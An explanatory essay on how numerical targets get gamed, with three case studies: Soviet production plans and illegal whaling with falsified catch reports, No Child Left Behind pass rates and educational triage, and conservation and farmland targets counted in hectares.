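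The best-known example, a Soviet nail factory, is probably not real. In the usual story, the factory makes only tiny nails when its target is the number of nails, and only huge ones when planners switch the target to weight. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon, apparently in 1954, of a crane holding up one gigantic nail. A worker asks who needs it, and an official replies that this is irrelevant because they have fulfilled the plan. *Newsweek* told the longer version as fact in 1957 and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. People who have looked for the factory have found the cartoon, the article and many similar cases, but no Soviet record of it. The *Newsweek* version may be a retelling of the joke, so the steel and chemical equipment cases are better evidence.

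### Last year's result and this month's rush

Planners often based a factory's next target on what it had just produced. Economists call this the ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The practice gave managers a reason to hide how much their factories could produce.

Suppose a factory has spare materials and can make 120 units this year, but only 110 in later years. Its target is 100. Workers get a bonus of 25 per cent of a year's salary for meeting the target and 60 per cent for beating it by a fifth, and planners raise the target to match any higher result but never lower it. If the factory makes 120, the workers collect 60 per cent this year and nothing in the next two, when the target is 120. If it stops at 100 each year, they collect 25 per cent each time, or 75 per cent in total. The country loses 20 units in the first year and 10 in each of the next two, while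 planners see the factory meet its target every year.

Managers could also protect themselves before the year began. They helped draft their own factories' plans, and they regularly understated what they could make so that they could exceed the plan later.

Monthly targets encouraged factories to rush work at the end of the month. Materials often arrived late, so a factory might do little for the first ten days and gather pace over the next ten. In the last ten days, its staff worked overtime with improvised tools and substitute materials. Russians called this *shturmovshchina*, or storming. Workers then slowed down to recover, and the cycle began again. A factory that made 20, 80 and 200 units in the three parts of a month reported the same 300 as one that made 100 in each, but customers who received the last 200 were likely to get worse goods. Late deliveries of materials would have caused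 some idle spells even without a monthly target, but the deadline gave factories a reason to make up the whole shortfall in a few days instead of delivering some of the goods late.

### The reform of 1965

Soviet economists discussed these problems openly, and a proposal by Liberman (1962), an economist in Kharkov, attracted particular attention. His *Improve Economic Management and Planning* argued that detailed plans and the bargaining over them were stifling industry. He wanted planners to give each enterprise only a few binding targets, especially for the mix of goods and delivery dates, and to let its managers draft the rest of the plan. Bonuses would depend on profitability, measured against a stable norm for each branch of industry. Because the norm would not rise after a good year, managers would also have lost their main reason for hiding capacity.

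The government adopted a version of this in September 1965, after trials that began with two clothing factories in 1964 and spread to about 400 enterprises. It cut obligatory targets from about 30 to nine. According to *Liberman Reforms*, a Soviet account of the change, a target for the volume of output sold replaced the one for gross output, and planners added one for profitability, calculated as an enterprise's profit divided by the value of its capital. Enterprises paid bonuses from a fund that depended on these two results, and could return unneeded supplies within ten days.

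The new measures fixed some of the old faults. A factory could no longer count goods that sat in its warehouse, and a manager who hoarded machines now lowered his own profitability. But sales in roubles still included the cost of materials, so the workshop that sewed coats from 60-rouble cloth would report more than twice the sales of the one that used 20-rouble cloth. Profit excludes the cost of the cloth, but it depends on prices, which officials still set. If they priced every coat at cost plus 5 per cent, the more expensive coat would earn 3.50 roubles and the cheaper one 1.50. Critics warned that enterprises would distort their mix of goods to raise profit. In 1966 a deputy director of the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, whose economists wanted a more thorough reform, said that introducing profit would have no effect unless the government also rebuilt the price system.

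Managers began with the easiest gains. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, another Soviet text, describes how enterprises ran down their stocks of raw materials, sold surplus finished goods, disposed of unneeded equipment and reorganised production. These were real improvements, but a factory can sell its surplus stock only once. Enterprises also gained the power to dismiss workers, which could raise profitability, although the country had no unemployment insurance. Investing in new equipment was harder because the labour and materials were often unavailable. Some of the trial factories had already had trouble with suppliers that still worked to the old targets.

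The government curtailed the reform after 1968, so it is hard to judge how managers would have behaved under the new targets once they had used up the easy gains. The old target seems to have survived on the whaling ships. Inspectors in the North Pacific were still writing about targets for gross output in 1967 and for raw output in 1968.

### Tonnes of whale

The Soviet Union had one factory ship in the Antarctic from 1946, and between 1959 and 1963 it added five more fleets there and in the North Pacific. The fleets had five-year, annual and monthly targets, according to *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2016), which draws on formerly secret reports and interviews with whalers and biologists. A crew that met its monthly target earned a bonus of 25 per cent of its salary, or 60 per cent if it exceeded the target by a fifth. A surplus in one month did not make up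 for a shortfall in the next, so crews had no reason to slow down after an early success.

The last few whales of a month could therefore be worth a great deal. A large fleet had more than a thousand people. If their basic pay averaged 100 roubles a month, moving from 99 to 100 per cent of the target would have earned them about 25,000 roubles in total. Officials could also punish failure by demoting captains, refusing to rehire workers and naming the culprits in reports. One report from 1965 blamed a catcher boat's poor month on the "neglect and passiveness of the crew".

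The main target was the raw weight of the whales the fleet caught. The ministry reviewed whaling together with fishing, where the weight of the whole catch is close to the weight of the product, but whalers discarded much or most of each animal. Staff usually could not weigh a whale, so they measured its length and looked up the weight in a table, and so a rotten whale counted as much as a fresh one. Catchers sometimes towed carcasses back from 200 nautical miles away, and many were unfit to process by the time they arrived. Crews measured these whales, then threw some back whole and stripped the others of any usable blubber before throwing the rest overboard.

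Separate targets for particular products did not prevent this. The table shows how two fleets performed against their plans.

| Per cent of plan | Sovetskaya Rossiya 1961/62 | Dalniy Vostok 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raw weight | 110.4 | 116.2 |
| Blubber for food | 100.9 | 81.1 |
| Best blubber for industry | 123.5 | 332.6 |
| Frozen meat for people | 177.3 | 166.9 |
| Frozen meat for animals | 97.0 | 88.6 |

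The Dalniy Vostok exceeded its main target by 16 per cent. It fell 19 per cent short on blubber for food but produced more than three times the planned amount of the best blubber for industry. In 1961/62, the Sovetskaya Rossiya fleet caught 142,000 tonnes of whale and recorded about 39,000 tonnes of products, little more than a quarter of the catch by weight. Boiling and drying account for some of the difference, so not all of it was waste.

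The ratchet operated here as well. The same fleet had a target of 128,500 tonnes in 1961/62 and exceeded it by 13,439 tonnes. The ministry raised the next target by 9,650 tonnes, or 72 per cent of the excess, and the fleet beat that one by 11.5 per cent. In other years the target rose by less, or with no clear connection to the previous result. Under a full ratchet, a fleet that beat its target by 10 per cent every year would be catching 61 per cent more after five years, an increase that no whale population could have sustained for long.

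Unlike the cautious factory managers, the whalers seem to have made little effort to hold down their catch. Fleets competed for the largest catch, and crews volunteered for higher targets to mark anniversaries. In one season the crew of the Slava promised Stalin 30,000 poods (about 500 tonnes) of whale oil above the plan. A big catch brought honours and publicity as well as money. A fleet that left whales in the sea also could not be sure of finding them the next year.

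### How the fleets made up the weight

The plan measured a catch by its raw weight, regardless of the whales' age, sex or species. International rules protected some species completely and prohibited killing calves, nursing females and whales below a minimum length, but a tonne of these counted as much toward the plan as a tonne of legal whale.

In a secret report on the 1956 season, the Soviet scientist Sergei Klumov objected to a target of 47,000 tonnes for the waters around the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The target assumed a catch of about 2,000 whales, but whalers there had caught fewer than 1,000 full-sized sperm whales in every earlier year, with two possible exceptions. Klumov warned that the target would force them to kill undersized ones.

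In 1966 the Dalniy Vostok fleet killed 6,006 whales in the North Pacific, 4,391 of them (73.1 per cent) illegally, and still missed its target. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham quote inspectors on the ship, who explained that legal whales alone would not have guaranteed the plan, so the fleet had allowed "all departures from the rules". The weather was bad, large filter-feeding whales had become scarce south of the Aleutian Islands, and many of the sperm whales further south were undersized.

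That season, the problem was the level of the target as well as the mix of whales caught. The fleet caught only 1,615 legal whales and would have needed almost four times as many to match its total catch with legal whales alone. It might have found more if it had not spent time on illegal ones, but it is hard to believe it could have found enough.

In 1967 the same fleet did much better against its plan, finishing the year at 121 per cent. Moscow wanted more filter-feeding whales for the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution, and the fleet had missed its August target. In September it went into the Okhotsk Sea and killed 126 North Pacific right whales, far exceeding its target for the month. Nineteenth-century whalers had already reduced the species to small numbers, and the international convention protected it. The inspector wrote that the fleet would have missed its yearly target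 if it had strictly followed the rules. About 72 per cent of its catch that season was undersized.

The 1968 season came closest to testing what would happen if inspectors enforced the rules. Early on, they imposed strict penalties. Illegal whales still supplied 44.5 per cent of the raw weight, and the fleet reached only 57.9 per cent of its monthly target. The ministry then told inspectors and captains to do whatever was necessary to fulfil the plan. Later, two telegrams arrived together, one calling the killing of illegal whales unacceptable and the other suggesting that the fleet add 12,000 tonnes to its target. The inspectors gave the captains their strictest warnings, the captains tried to avoid nursing females, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. It then went on killing undersized whales and nursing females until the end of the season.

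This evidence is unusually direct, because people with strong reasons to excuse the fleets wrote in secret documents that the plan required the violations. It comes mainly from the North Pacific in the late 1960s, when whales had become scarce, but in the Antarctic fleets broke the rules while whales were still plentiful. In two seasons from 1959 to 1961, the Slava and the Sovetskaya Ukraina killed about 25,000 humpbacks. Scientists on the Sovetskaya Rossiya reported that its crew killed 373 humpbacks in one January, including 42 no longer than 8 metres, almost all of them calves. The scientists did not blame the whalers, because they thought the crew could not otherwise have met the target with the groups of whales it had found.

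The inspectors were badly placed to stop any of this because the ministry that set the targets also employed them, and they received the same bonuses as the crew. One inspection team listed its main tasks as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing the number of violations. In 1968 inspectors on another fleet, the Vladivostok, recorded 869 illegal whales but issued only 91 fines, for a total of 1,540 roubles, or less than two roubles per illegal whale.

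### True figures in Moscow, false ones abroad

Officials in Moscow could read that a fleet had met its target with undersized and protected whales. This was redistribution, because the weight was mostly real but the fleet had reached it in a harmful way. But the Soviet Union falsified its reports to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, which compiled every country's catches. At the end of each season, an officer called the engineer of whaling played the main part in preparing the false figures. Commanders also told crews what to say if anyone asked about the catch during the voyage home.

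The difference between what the fleets killed in the Antarctic and what they reported is now well documented. Scientists were supposed to destroy the forms that crews filled in for each whale, but the biologist Dmitriy Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 of them. The next table gives Ivashchenko and Clapham's totals for the main species from 1946 to 1986.

| Antarctic catch | Reported | Killed |
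|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The gap was largest for humpbacks, with about 18 killed for every one reported. Their numbers east of Australia fell so quickly that shore whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close. By contrast, the fleets reported about 8,000 more fin whales than they killed, probably in part to make their totals look credible, although Ivashchenko and Clapham could not establish the exact reason.

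The abstract of *Too Much Is Never Enough* puts the number of unreported whales at 178,726 for all oceans, while the text and tables give 177,130. The difference is less than 1 per cent, but both figures are net totals, calculated by subtracting the catches that the fleets made up from those they left out of their reports. Adding up only the under-reported species in the same tables gives a total of about 190,000.

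The false reports also led the International Whaling Commission to make matters worse. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reported catching mostly males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum length for sperm whales from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take females instead, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

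Some of the falsification was in internal Soviet reports. In 1968 the Vladivostok fleet killed about 130 bowhead whales, another protected species. The fleet's scientists and inspector recorded them, but its production report left them out and listed more fin and sei whales instead. Ivashchenko and colleagues find this odd, since production reports were also secret.

It is harder to say whose purpose the target defeated. Soviet planners claimed to use natural resources on a scientific basis, and the plan failed completely by that standard. In 1967 the fleets' own scientists reported that whales had declined so sharply in three years that the industry was already having to cut its targets. If the ministry mainly wanted meat and fat, the fleets served it better, although they dumped a great deal of both. But the telegrams of 1968 suggest that some senior officials cared most about the tonnage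 itself. In that case the crews were giving those officials what they wanted, not deceiving them, at the expense of the whales and of the other countries that had agreed to limit their catches.

The ministry set its targets with little regard for the international ceiling. For 1966/67 the whaling countries allotted the Soviet Union 1,067 blue whale units for three fleets. The Sovetskaya Rossiya alone killed whales equal to 1,018 units that season, plus 3,487 sperm whales, which did not count towards the limit. It exceeded its production target by 36 per cent.

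False reports also had causes other than state planning. By one account that Ivashchenko and Clapham cite, Japanese catcher boats had individual quotas and earned more for large whales, so their crews killed several whales and delivered only the largest. This practice could have left several hundred whales per fleet out of the statistics. A profit target might not have restrained the Soviet fleets either, because their internal reports suggest that the large new ones were profitable at Soviet prices until the end of the 1960s.

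Outside inspection had more effect. At a meeting in Moscow in 1961, Soviet officials heard that 60 per cent of their fleets' Antarctic catch broke the rules, and the fleets' scientists expected to lose that part of it if foreign observers came aboard. The Soviet delegation helped delay an observer scheme until 1972. Once the scheme began, the large-scale illegal catches stopped, but some fleets falsified their figures for a few more years. The observers on Soviet ships came from Japan, which was buying Soviet whale meat, and at least some of them knew about the falsification.

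## School pass rates and the pupils near the cut-off

The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, set yearly targets for the pass rates of American public schools. A school's pass rate was the percentage of its pupils who scored above the line their state called proficient. The easiest way to raise it was to help pupils just below the line. Some schools did this, and in Chicago pupils in the middle improved while the weakest gained nothing. But several large studies of other places found little sign that schools had neglected their weakest pupils.

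### What the Act counted

Earlier federal policy had concentrated on inputs such as teacher training and smaller classes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accountability Issues and Reauthorization of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act*. The 2001 Act focused on results, requiring states to test pupils in reading and maths every year from grade 3 to grade 8, roughly ages 8 to 14, and once in high school. Each state chose its own tests and pass mark, and set target pass rates that would rise to 100 per cent by 2014. A school that met the target then in force had made "adequate yearly progress". Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and repeatedly missed the target faced increasingly severe penalties.

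Suppose a class of ten will sit a test with a pass mark of 70. The teacher has 100 hours for individual help and plans to give each pupil ten. Each hour she moves from one pupil to another lowers the first pupil's score by a point and raises the second's by a point. The table shows what happens if she moves hours so that as many pupils as possible pass.

| Pupil | Score with equal hours | Change in hours | New score |
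|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | −10 | 14 |
| B | 38 | −10 | 28 |
| C | 51 | +19 | 70 |
| D | 60 | +10 | 70 |
| E | 66 | +4 | 70 |
| F | 69 | +1 | 70 |
| G | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| H | 79 | 0 | 79 |
| I | 86 | −4 | 82 |
| J | 93 | −10 | 83 |

The pass rate doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, while the average score stays at 64. One extra hour for F adds ten percentage points to the pass rate, but an extra hour for A or J adds nothing, because A is 46 points short and J passes without any help. If this year's target were only 60 per cent, the teacher could reach it by moving five hours to E and F, and would lose no passes by taking those hours from pupils who would pass or fail either way.

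Real teachers do not know exactly what a pupil will score, so they favour a wider group. If actual scores vary around expected scores with a standard deviation of five points, an extra point raises the chance of passing by about 8 percentage points for a pupil expected to score 70, the pass mark. It adds about 6 for a pupil expected to score 66 or 74, about 1 for a pupil expected to score 60, and almost nothing for one expected to score 51. Teachers therefore also give attention to pupils expected to score slightly above the pass mark, in case they fall below it.

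A rising pass rate is also hard to interpret. Elementary pass rates in Washington, D.C., rose by 8 percentage points in reading and 11 in maths. According to an opinion piece in Education Week (2009), journalists took this as evidence that the head of the city's schools was succeeding. In a class of 25, a rise of 8 points means two more pupils passed. Those two might have moved up by one mark or by thirty, and the other 23 might have improved or fallen back.

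### Bubble kids in a Texas school

The sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings observed how teachers responded to a pass-rate target at an urban elementary school in Texas, which had its own system for rating schools. *Below the bubble* (2005) calls their practices "educational triage", after the way doctors in an emergency sort patients into those who will recover anyway, those whom treatment can save and those beyond help. The school diverted resources to "bubble kids", pupils who were close to passing the state test. It also favoured "accountable" pupils, whose scores affected the school's rating, over those whose scores did not. Teachers referred some of the pupils whose scores might lower the rating to special education.

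In a later article, Booher-Jennings quoted a consultant who had told teachers to colour the safe cases green, pupils who could pass with a little help yellow, and the hopeless cases red, along with any pupils who did not count. The teachers were then to concentrate on the yellow group.

The Texas study explains how people who chose to work with children can come to practise triage. The district and the wider system defined good teaching as high scores, and teachers came to judge themselves and each other in the same way. In a newspaper commentary, *No Child's mandates failing some students*, Booher-Jennings (2006) held policymakers responsible, since teachers who practised triage were doing what the Act rewarded. She pointed out that, with a pass mark of 70, a school earned no credit for raising a pupil's score from 15 to 69 or from 70 to 95, but did earn credit for raising one from 69 to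 71.

Her research covered one school. It shows that triage occurred there and how teachers justified it, but not how common triage was or how much the other pupils lost.

### Chicago before and after the rules

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tried to measure the effect on pupils. Chicago pupils took the Illinois state test in grade 3 and again in grade 5. Little depended on the results until 2002, when the test began to count under the federal Act. Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders tested in 2002 with those tested in 2001, who had similar third-grade scores but had not been taught under the new rules. They sorted pupils into ten groups by their earlier results and checked whether the 2002 pupils in each group did better than expected.

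Pupils in the middle of the range made notable gains in both reading and maths. The bottom fifth scored no higher, and the evidence of gains among the very best pupils was mixed. In the made-up class, this would be like C to F gaining while A and B stayed the same instead of losing ground. A school system that gives all its extra effort to some pupils can leave others behind, even if it takes nothing from them.

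Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern after 1996, when Chicago introduced its own rating system using a different test, which makes another cause, such as a new textbook that suited average pupils, less likely. Under that system, fifth- and sixth-graders counted towards a school's rating if they reached the national norm, but sixth-graders also had to reach a lower score to move up to the next grade. Low-achieving sixth-graders benefited more than low-achieving fifth-graders. A general improvement in teaching would not explain that difference, so teachers seem to have shifted their attention to pupils near whichever cut-off applied.

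Results from Washington State also showed larger gains in the middle of the range than at either end. In Texas, Randall Reback found that schools' response depended on the subject. According to a summary of his work in Education Week (2008), schools with more to gain from reading scores concentrated on the reading of particular pupils, and both those pupils' maths and everyone else's reading suffered. Reback thought it was "entirely subjective" whether this was good or bad. If the purpose is to bring pupils up to a minimum level, a system that concentrates help below the line may be working as intended. This argument justifies the treatment of pupil F better than that of pupil A, who is also below the minimum.

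### Subjects and pupils that did not count

The pass rate also left out some subjects. Under the Act, schools moved time from science and social studies to reading without, on the whole, spending more time on core academic subjects. The extra reading lessons could raise a pupil's score by making her a better reader, but she could learn less history as a result.

The economist Brian Jacob found the same substitution in Chicago after the 1996 reform. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), he reported that maths and reading scores rose sharply compared with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that carried no penalties. His analysis of individual questions suggested that much of the gain came from skills specific to the test that counted, and from pupils trying harder on it. Teachers also placed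 more pupils in special education and made more pupils repeat a year before they reached the tests that counted.

Chicago excluded the scores of pupils in special education, which gave schools a reason to place weak pupils there. In the class of ten, moving A and B into special education would raise the pass rate from 40 to 50 per cent even if no pupil learned more. Cohen (2007), in *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement*, used the fact that schools differed in how far they could avoid penalties this way, depending on their results before the policy began. Pupils moved to raise the pass rate may still get a different teacher or a slower course, and some may have needed the extra help. The federal Act made this kind of avoidance harder by requiring schools to test at least 95 per cent of pupils and by counting pupils with disabilities as a separate group.

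The national evidence on untested material is more encouraging than Chicago's. Because each state set its own requirements, a school on the borderline in one state would have been almost certain to pass, or almost certain to fail, in another. A study summarised by Columbia Business School used these differences to compare pupils. Pressure from the Act made teachers feel less secure in their jobs and led untenured teachers in tested grades to work longer hours. Yet its effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning, and on their scores in low-stakes tests of reading, maths and science, were neutral or positive. Schools may have cut time for science without measurably harming pupils' learning of it on average, or pupils who read better may have got more out of the remaining lessons.

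### Studies that found little or no triage

The strongest evidence against triage came from Matthew Springer, who studied about 300,000 pupils in a western state from 2002 to 2005. The state tested pupils in autumn and spring. Within days of the autumn test, schools received a projection of each pupil's spring result, so teachers could identify the pupils near the cut-off.

In *Accountability Incentives*, published in Education Next, Springer tested whether maths gains peaked among pupils near the cut-off. In schools that had missed their target the year before, he found instead that the lowest-performing pupils gained about 0.20 standard deviations more than expected, roughly twice as much as pupils just below the cut-off. Pupils already above it did not lose ground in those schools. Stronger pupils did lose ground in schools that had met their target, which is hard to attribute to the threat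 of penalties. The journal version, *The influence of an NCLB accountability plan* (Springer, 2008), also concluded that weaker pupils' gains did not come at the expense of stronger pupils.

Springer's design could detect whether failing schools behaved differently from other schools, but it would have missed triage that all schools practised equally. He divided pupils into 20 groups by their autumn score and compared each pupil's gain with the gains of others in the same group, because very low scores tend to rise and very high ones to fall when people retake a test. If every school in the state had neglected its weakest pupils equally, those pupils' gains would have looked normal compared with the rest of their group. Neal and Schanzenbach's comparison can detect a change common to all schools, but it depends on the two cohorts being otherwise alike.

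Springer's state also differed from Chicago. It was largely rural, with small schools, and about 83 per cent of its pupils were white. Its pass rates in maths ranged from 53 to 90 per cent, depending on the grade and year. Where 90 per cent pass, even many of the weakest pupils are close enough to the cut-off to reach it, and a school that wants to raise its rate has to help them. Chicago had far more pupils who were too far below the cut-off to reach it. Some evidence also suggests that triage is most pronounced in the lowest-performing schools. Springer warned against generalising to more diverse states, and noted that schools might have neglected subjects he did not measure.

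Another approach uses the years when states were phasing in the Act and could choose which grades counted. Ballou and Springer (2009), in *Achievement Trade-Offs and No Child Left Behind*, applied it to more than two million pupils in seven states. They found some trade-off between groups of pupils, but at best mixed evidence that those far below the line had suffered. The published version, *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (Ballou and Springer, 2017), compared maths results in the same grade before and after that grade began to count. In general, gains near the line did not come at the expense of pupils far below it, though there were inconsistent signs that pupils at the top lost out. This design can detect changes that all schools made, so it challenges the Chicago result more seriously than Springer's first study did. It could still miss triage if schools had begun shifting resources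 before a grade counted.

In North Carolina, Ladd and Lauen (2009) followed pupils over ten years and found little or no evidence that schools ignored those far below the cut-off. The state had rewarded schools for their pupils' progress since the 1990s, so teachers already had a reason to help pupils who would not pass.

Pressure on schools can change the gap between strong and weak pupils on the high-stakes test while leaving it unchanged on low-stakes tests of similar skills. In that case, teachers may be coaching pupils near the cut-off in the format of the high-stakes test, which harms the other pupils less than losing real teaching would.

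The studies suggest that the incentive was real but that schools did not always act on it. Triage is most plausible in low-scoring city schools with many pupils far below the cut-off. Harm to the top pupils appears in several places, but not consistently. There is little evidence that the Act made the weakest pupils worse off outside particular schools and districts.

### Why subgroup pass rates left the incentive in place

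Congress knew that a school's overall pass rate could hide differences between groups, so it required schools to reach the target separately for each main racial and ethnic group, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. In Springer's state, a school had to meet the standard in both reading and maths for all pupils and for up to ten subgroups, making up to 22 pass rates.

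These separate limits stopped a school from making up for failure in one group with success in another, but they did not change what counted as success within a group. Suppose that A, C, E, F and H in the class of ten come from poor families. With equal hours, only H would pass, so the group's pass rate would be 20 per cent. If the target is 60 per cent, the teacher can reach it by moving five hours from A to E and F. This leaves A, the weakest pupil in the group, worse off.

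When subgroups have their own targets, a pupil just below the line matters more to the school if their group is about to miss its target than an identical pupil in a group safely above it. Small groups might not count, because each state set a minimum number of pupils. In a state with a minimum of 30, a school with five pupils learning English had no separate pass rate to meet for them. The Thomas B. Fordham Institute's *Accountability Illusion* (2009) applied different states' rules to the same schools, including their minimum group sizes and the margins of error they allowed, to test how much such rules mattered.

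More subgroups would help only up to a point. If each subgroup contained one pupil, the school would need every child to pass and could no longer offset one pupil's failure with another's pass. The Act's goal of 100 per cent by 2014 would have had the same effect in theory, but a school with pupils like A could not reach it, and a target that a school is certain to miss gives it no reason to choose one pupil over another.

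### Giving credit for growth

Booher-Jennings and many others proposed crediting schools for pupils' improvement even when the pupils did not pass. In the class of ten, the average score is 64 under both plans, so a measure of average gain would not reward the teacher for moving hours to C, D, E and F. She would have reason to move an hour only if another pupil would gain more from it. Such a measure may still leave some pupils behind, because a point for J counts as much as a point for A, and J may be quicker to teach.

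In 2005 the federal government began a pilot that let some states, starting with North Carolina and Tennessee, count pupils' growth towards proficiency when deciding whether schools had made adequate yearly progress. Pupil B, who is 32 points short, might have three years to catch up and would need to gain about 11 points a year. The school now had a good reason to help B if B was on course to gain 10 points a year, but little more reason than before if B was on course to gain only 3. The pilot still used a cut-off but set a different one for each pupil, which brought more pupils within reach.

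North Carolina's schools faced both the federal pass rate and the state's own growth measure, so the two kinds of target can be compared directly. Ladd and Lauen found that pressure from either one raised the scores of pupils below the line, more clearly in maths than in reading. However, pass-rate pressure lowered the reading scores of higher-performing pupils, and these losses were larger in total than the gains at the bottom. Growth pressure did not have this effect. This is good evidence that growth measures protect pupils above the line, but it does not show that they prevent the neglect of pupils far below it, since those pupils had not been neglected.

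In 2015 Congress replaced the 2001 Act with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which dropped the demand for 100 per cent proficiency and let states set their own goals. It kept annual tests and separate results for subgroups. For elementary and middle schools, states must still count proficiency, but can add a measure of growth or another academic indicator. Nearly all chose growth, and some also give schools partial credit for pupils who move up a level but remain below the pass mark. Schools therefore still have an incentive to focus on pupils near the cut-off, and its strength depends on how much weight each state gives to the pass rate.

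Schools' incentives also depend on how a state combines pupils' growth into one figure. Many states compare each pupil with others who had similar past scores and assign a growth percentile from 1 to 99. Some then report the school's median. If five pupils have growth percentiles of 10, 30, 48, 70 and 90, the median is 48. A teacher who raises the lowest from 10 to 45 leaves the median unchanged, although the mean rises from 49.6 to 56.6. Using the median therefore again gives schools more reason to focus on pupils in the middle than on those at either end.

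Growth measures are also less precise, because each gain combines the errors of two tests. If a single score has a standard error of five points, the gain between two tests has one of about seven. Averaged over a class of 25, the error is still 1.4 points, which may be as large as the difference between an ordinary class and a good one. And because last year's score is the baseline, a strong result makes the next target harder, as in the Soviet ratchet. A school could benefit from low scores in grade 3, the first tested year, although they would lower its pass rate. Measuring growth also requires tests every year, so when states cancelled theirs in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, they lost the baseline for the following year.

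## Conservation and farmland targets counted in hectares

Nearly 200 governments have agreed to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. In China, a 1998 rule requires farmland lost to construction to be replaced with an equal area of new farmland. Both targets count hectares, although one hectare can do far more for wildlife or the food supply than another. Governments have tended to protect steep, remote land that few people wanted to clear, and China's new fields are mostly less productive than the ones they replaced. Officials could produce these results without cheating, because the easiest land to set aside is usually also the cheapest.

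### What governments promised to protect

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted Aichi Target 11, agreeing to protect 17 per cent of land and inland waters and 10 per cent of the sea by 2020. The target also called for protected areas to be well managed, fairly run, connected to each other and representative of different ecosystems. In 2022 its successor, Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal framework, raised both percentages to 30 and kept similar conditions. In *As world gears up for this year's biggest biodiversity talks*, Bingham, who leads the United Nations team that tracks the target, describes the 30 per cent as only one part of it. She lists the other conditions, including that protected areas should be in the places that most need conserving.

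The area figure dominated anyway because, as Barnes, Glew and colleagues (2018) explain in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, it is simple, comparable between countries and cheap to measure. The other conditions had no such number, so it was hard to show that a government had failed to meet them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to judging a health service by its number of beds, without asking whether it has trained staff or its patients survive.

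They list ways in which pursuing area could backfire. Governments may protect places that nobody threatens, create "paper parks" with no money or staff, or spread the same rangers over more land. They may also stop trying once they pass the threshold. This argument is based on incentives and does not measure how often each of these happens, but other researchers have measured where protected areas lie.

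### High, steep and far from roads

Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, studied the 147 countries that protected at least 100 km² of land. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and tested whether features such as slope helped predict which squares were protected. The table shows how many countries had a statistically significant link between each feature and protection.

| Feature | Countries protecting more where it is higher | Countries protecting more where it is lower |
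|---|---|---|
| Slope | 107 | 25 |
| Elevation | 88 | 52 |
| Distance from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Distance from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Number of species | 50 | 80 |

They then combined the features into a single estimate of how likely each square was to be protected. In the median country, the estimate was three times as high for protected squares as for unprotected ones. If governments had placed their parks at random, it would have been about the same for both groups. The most strictly protected areas were on even steeper and higher land than the rest.

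These data come from 2007, so Aichi Target 11 cannot have created the pattern. Governments already favoured such land, and a target in hectares gave them no reason to stop. According to Barnes and colleagues, protected areas became only slightly more representative of the world's ecosystems over the following decade, no more than they would have if governments had chosen the new sites at random.

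### Comparing like with like

The location of a park affects how much forest it saves. A hypothetical country has 10,000 km² of forest, half of it lowland and half mountain. Without parks, farmers would clear 40 per cent of the lowland forest and 2 per cent of the mountain forest over 20 years. The government protects 1,700 km², or 17 per cent of the total, and enforces the law perfectly. This saves 34 km² if the protected forest is all in the mountains and 680 km² if it is all in the lowlands, assuming that farmers do not clear more land elsewhere.

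Nobody clears forest inside the mountain parks, while farmers clear about 25 per cent of the forest outside. A researcher who attributed this whole difference to protection would conclude that the parks saved about 423 km² of forest, more than twelve times the true figure.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by matching. They pair each protected plot with the unprotected plot most like it in slope, elevation, distance from roads and other features that affect clearing, then compare plots only within these pairs. In the example, comparing each mountain park with unprotected mountain forest, of which farmers clear 2 per cent, lowers the estimate to 34 km².

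*Global protected area impacts* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2010) applied this method to the same 147 countries. In a worldwide sample for the year 2000, about 94 per cent of protected land still had natural vegetation, compared with 78 per cent of unprotected land. This simple comparison put the benefit of protection at 16 percentage points, but matching reduced it to 4. Controlling for the type of land lowered the estimate in about 80 per cent of countries.

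Protection still appeared to help in about three-quarters of countries, though not all of those results were statistically significant. It generally helped more on flat land and near cities, where there was more pressure to clear land. Matching can only account for mapped features, so the remaining 4 points may overstate or understate the effect of protection.

The same problem affects deforestation figures from the Amazon. According to *Protected Areas' Impacts on Brazilian Amazon Deforestation*, people cleared about 0.5 per cent of the forest in protected areas between 2000 and 2004, and more than 5 per cent outside them. But forest far from roads and cities was less likely to be cleared even without protection, so the tenfold gap does not measure how much clearing protection prevented.

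A park may show little effect when compared with similar unprotected land, either because protection has failed or because nobody wanted to clear the forest. *The effectiveness of global protected areas for climate change mitigation* found that most protected areas had avoided carbon emissions by this comparison. Where the difference was small, the satellite data could not show which explanation was right. A government would need better enforcement if protection had failed, but a different location for its next park if the forest was never under threat.

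### Reserves at sea and parks on paper

Marine reserves have developed in a similar way. *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea* (Devillers, Pressey and colleagues, 2015) calls reserves "residual" if they are in places that commercial users do not want. It argues that politicians have strong reasons to create such reserves, since they avoid conflict with industries such as fishing, and will probably keep creating them for as long as governments measure success in square kilometres.

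Protecting part of each region of the sea may not be enough, because conditions vary within a region. Devillers and colleagues suggest that this variation may have led planners to ban fishing in places that were unsuitable for trawling anyway. If different species live where the trawlers go, the reserves will leave them exposed. The whaling commission's limits for each whale stock were meant to prevent a similar problem.

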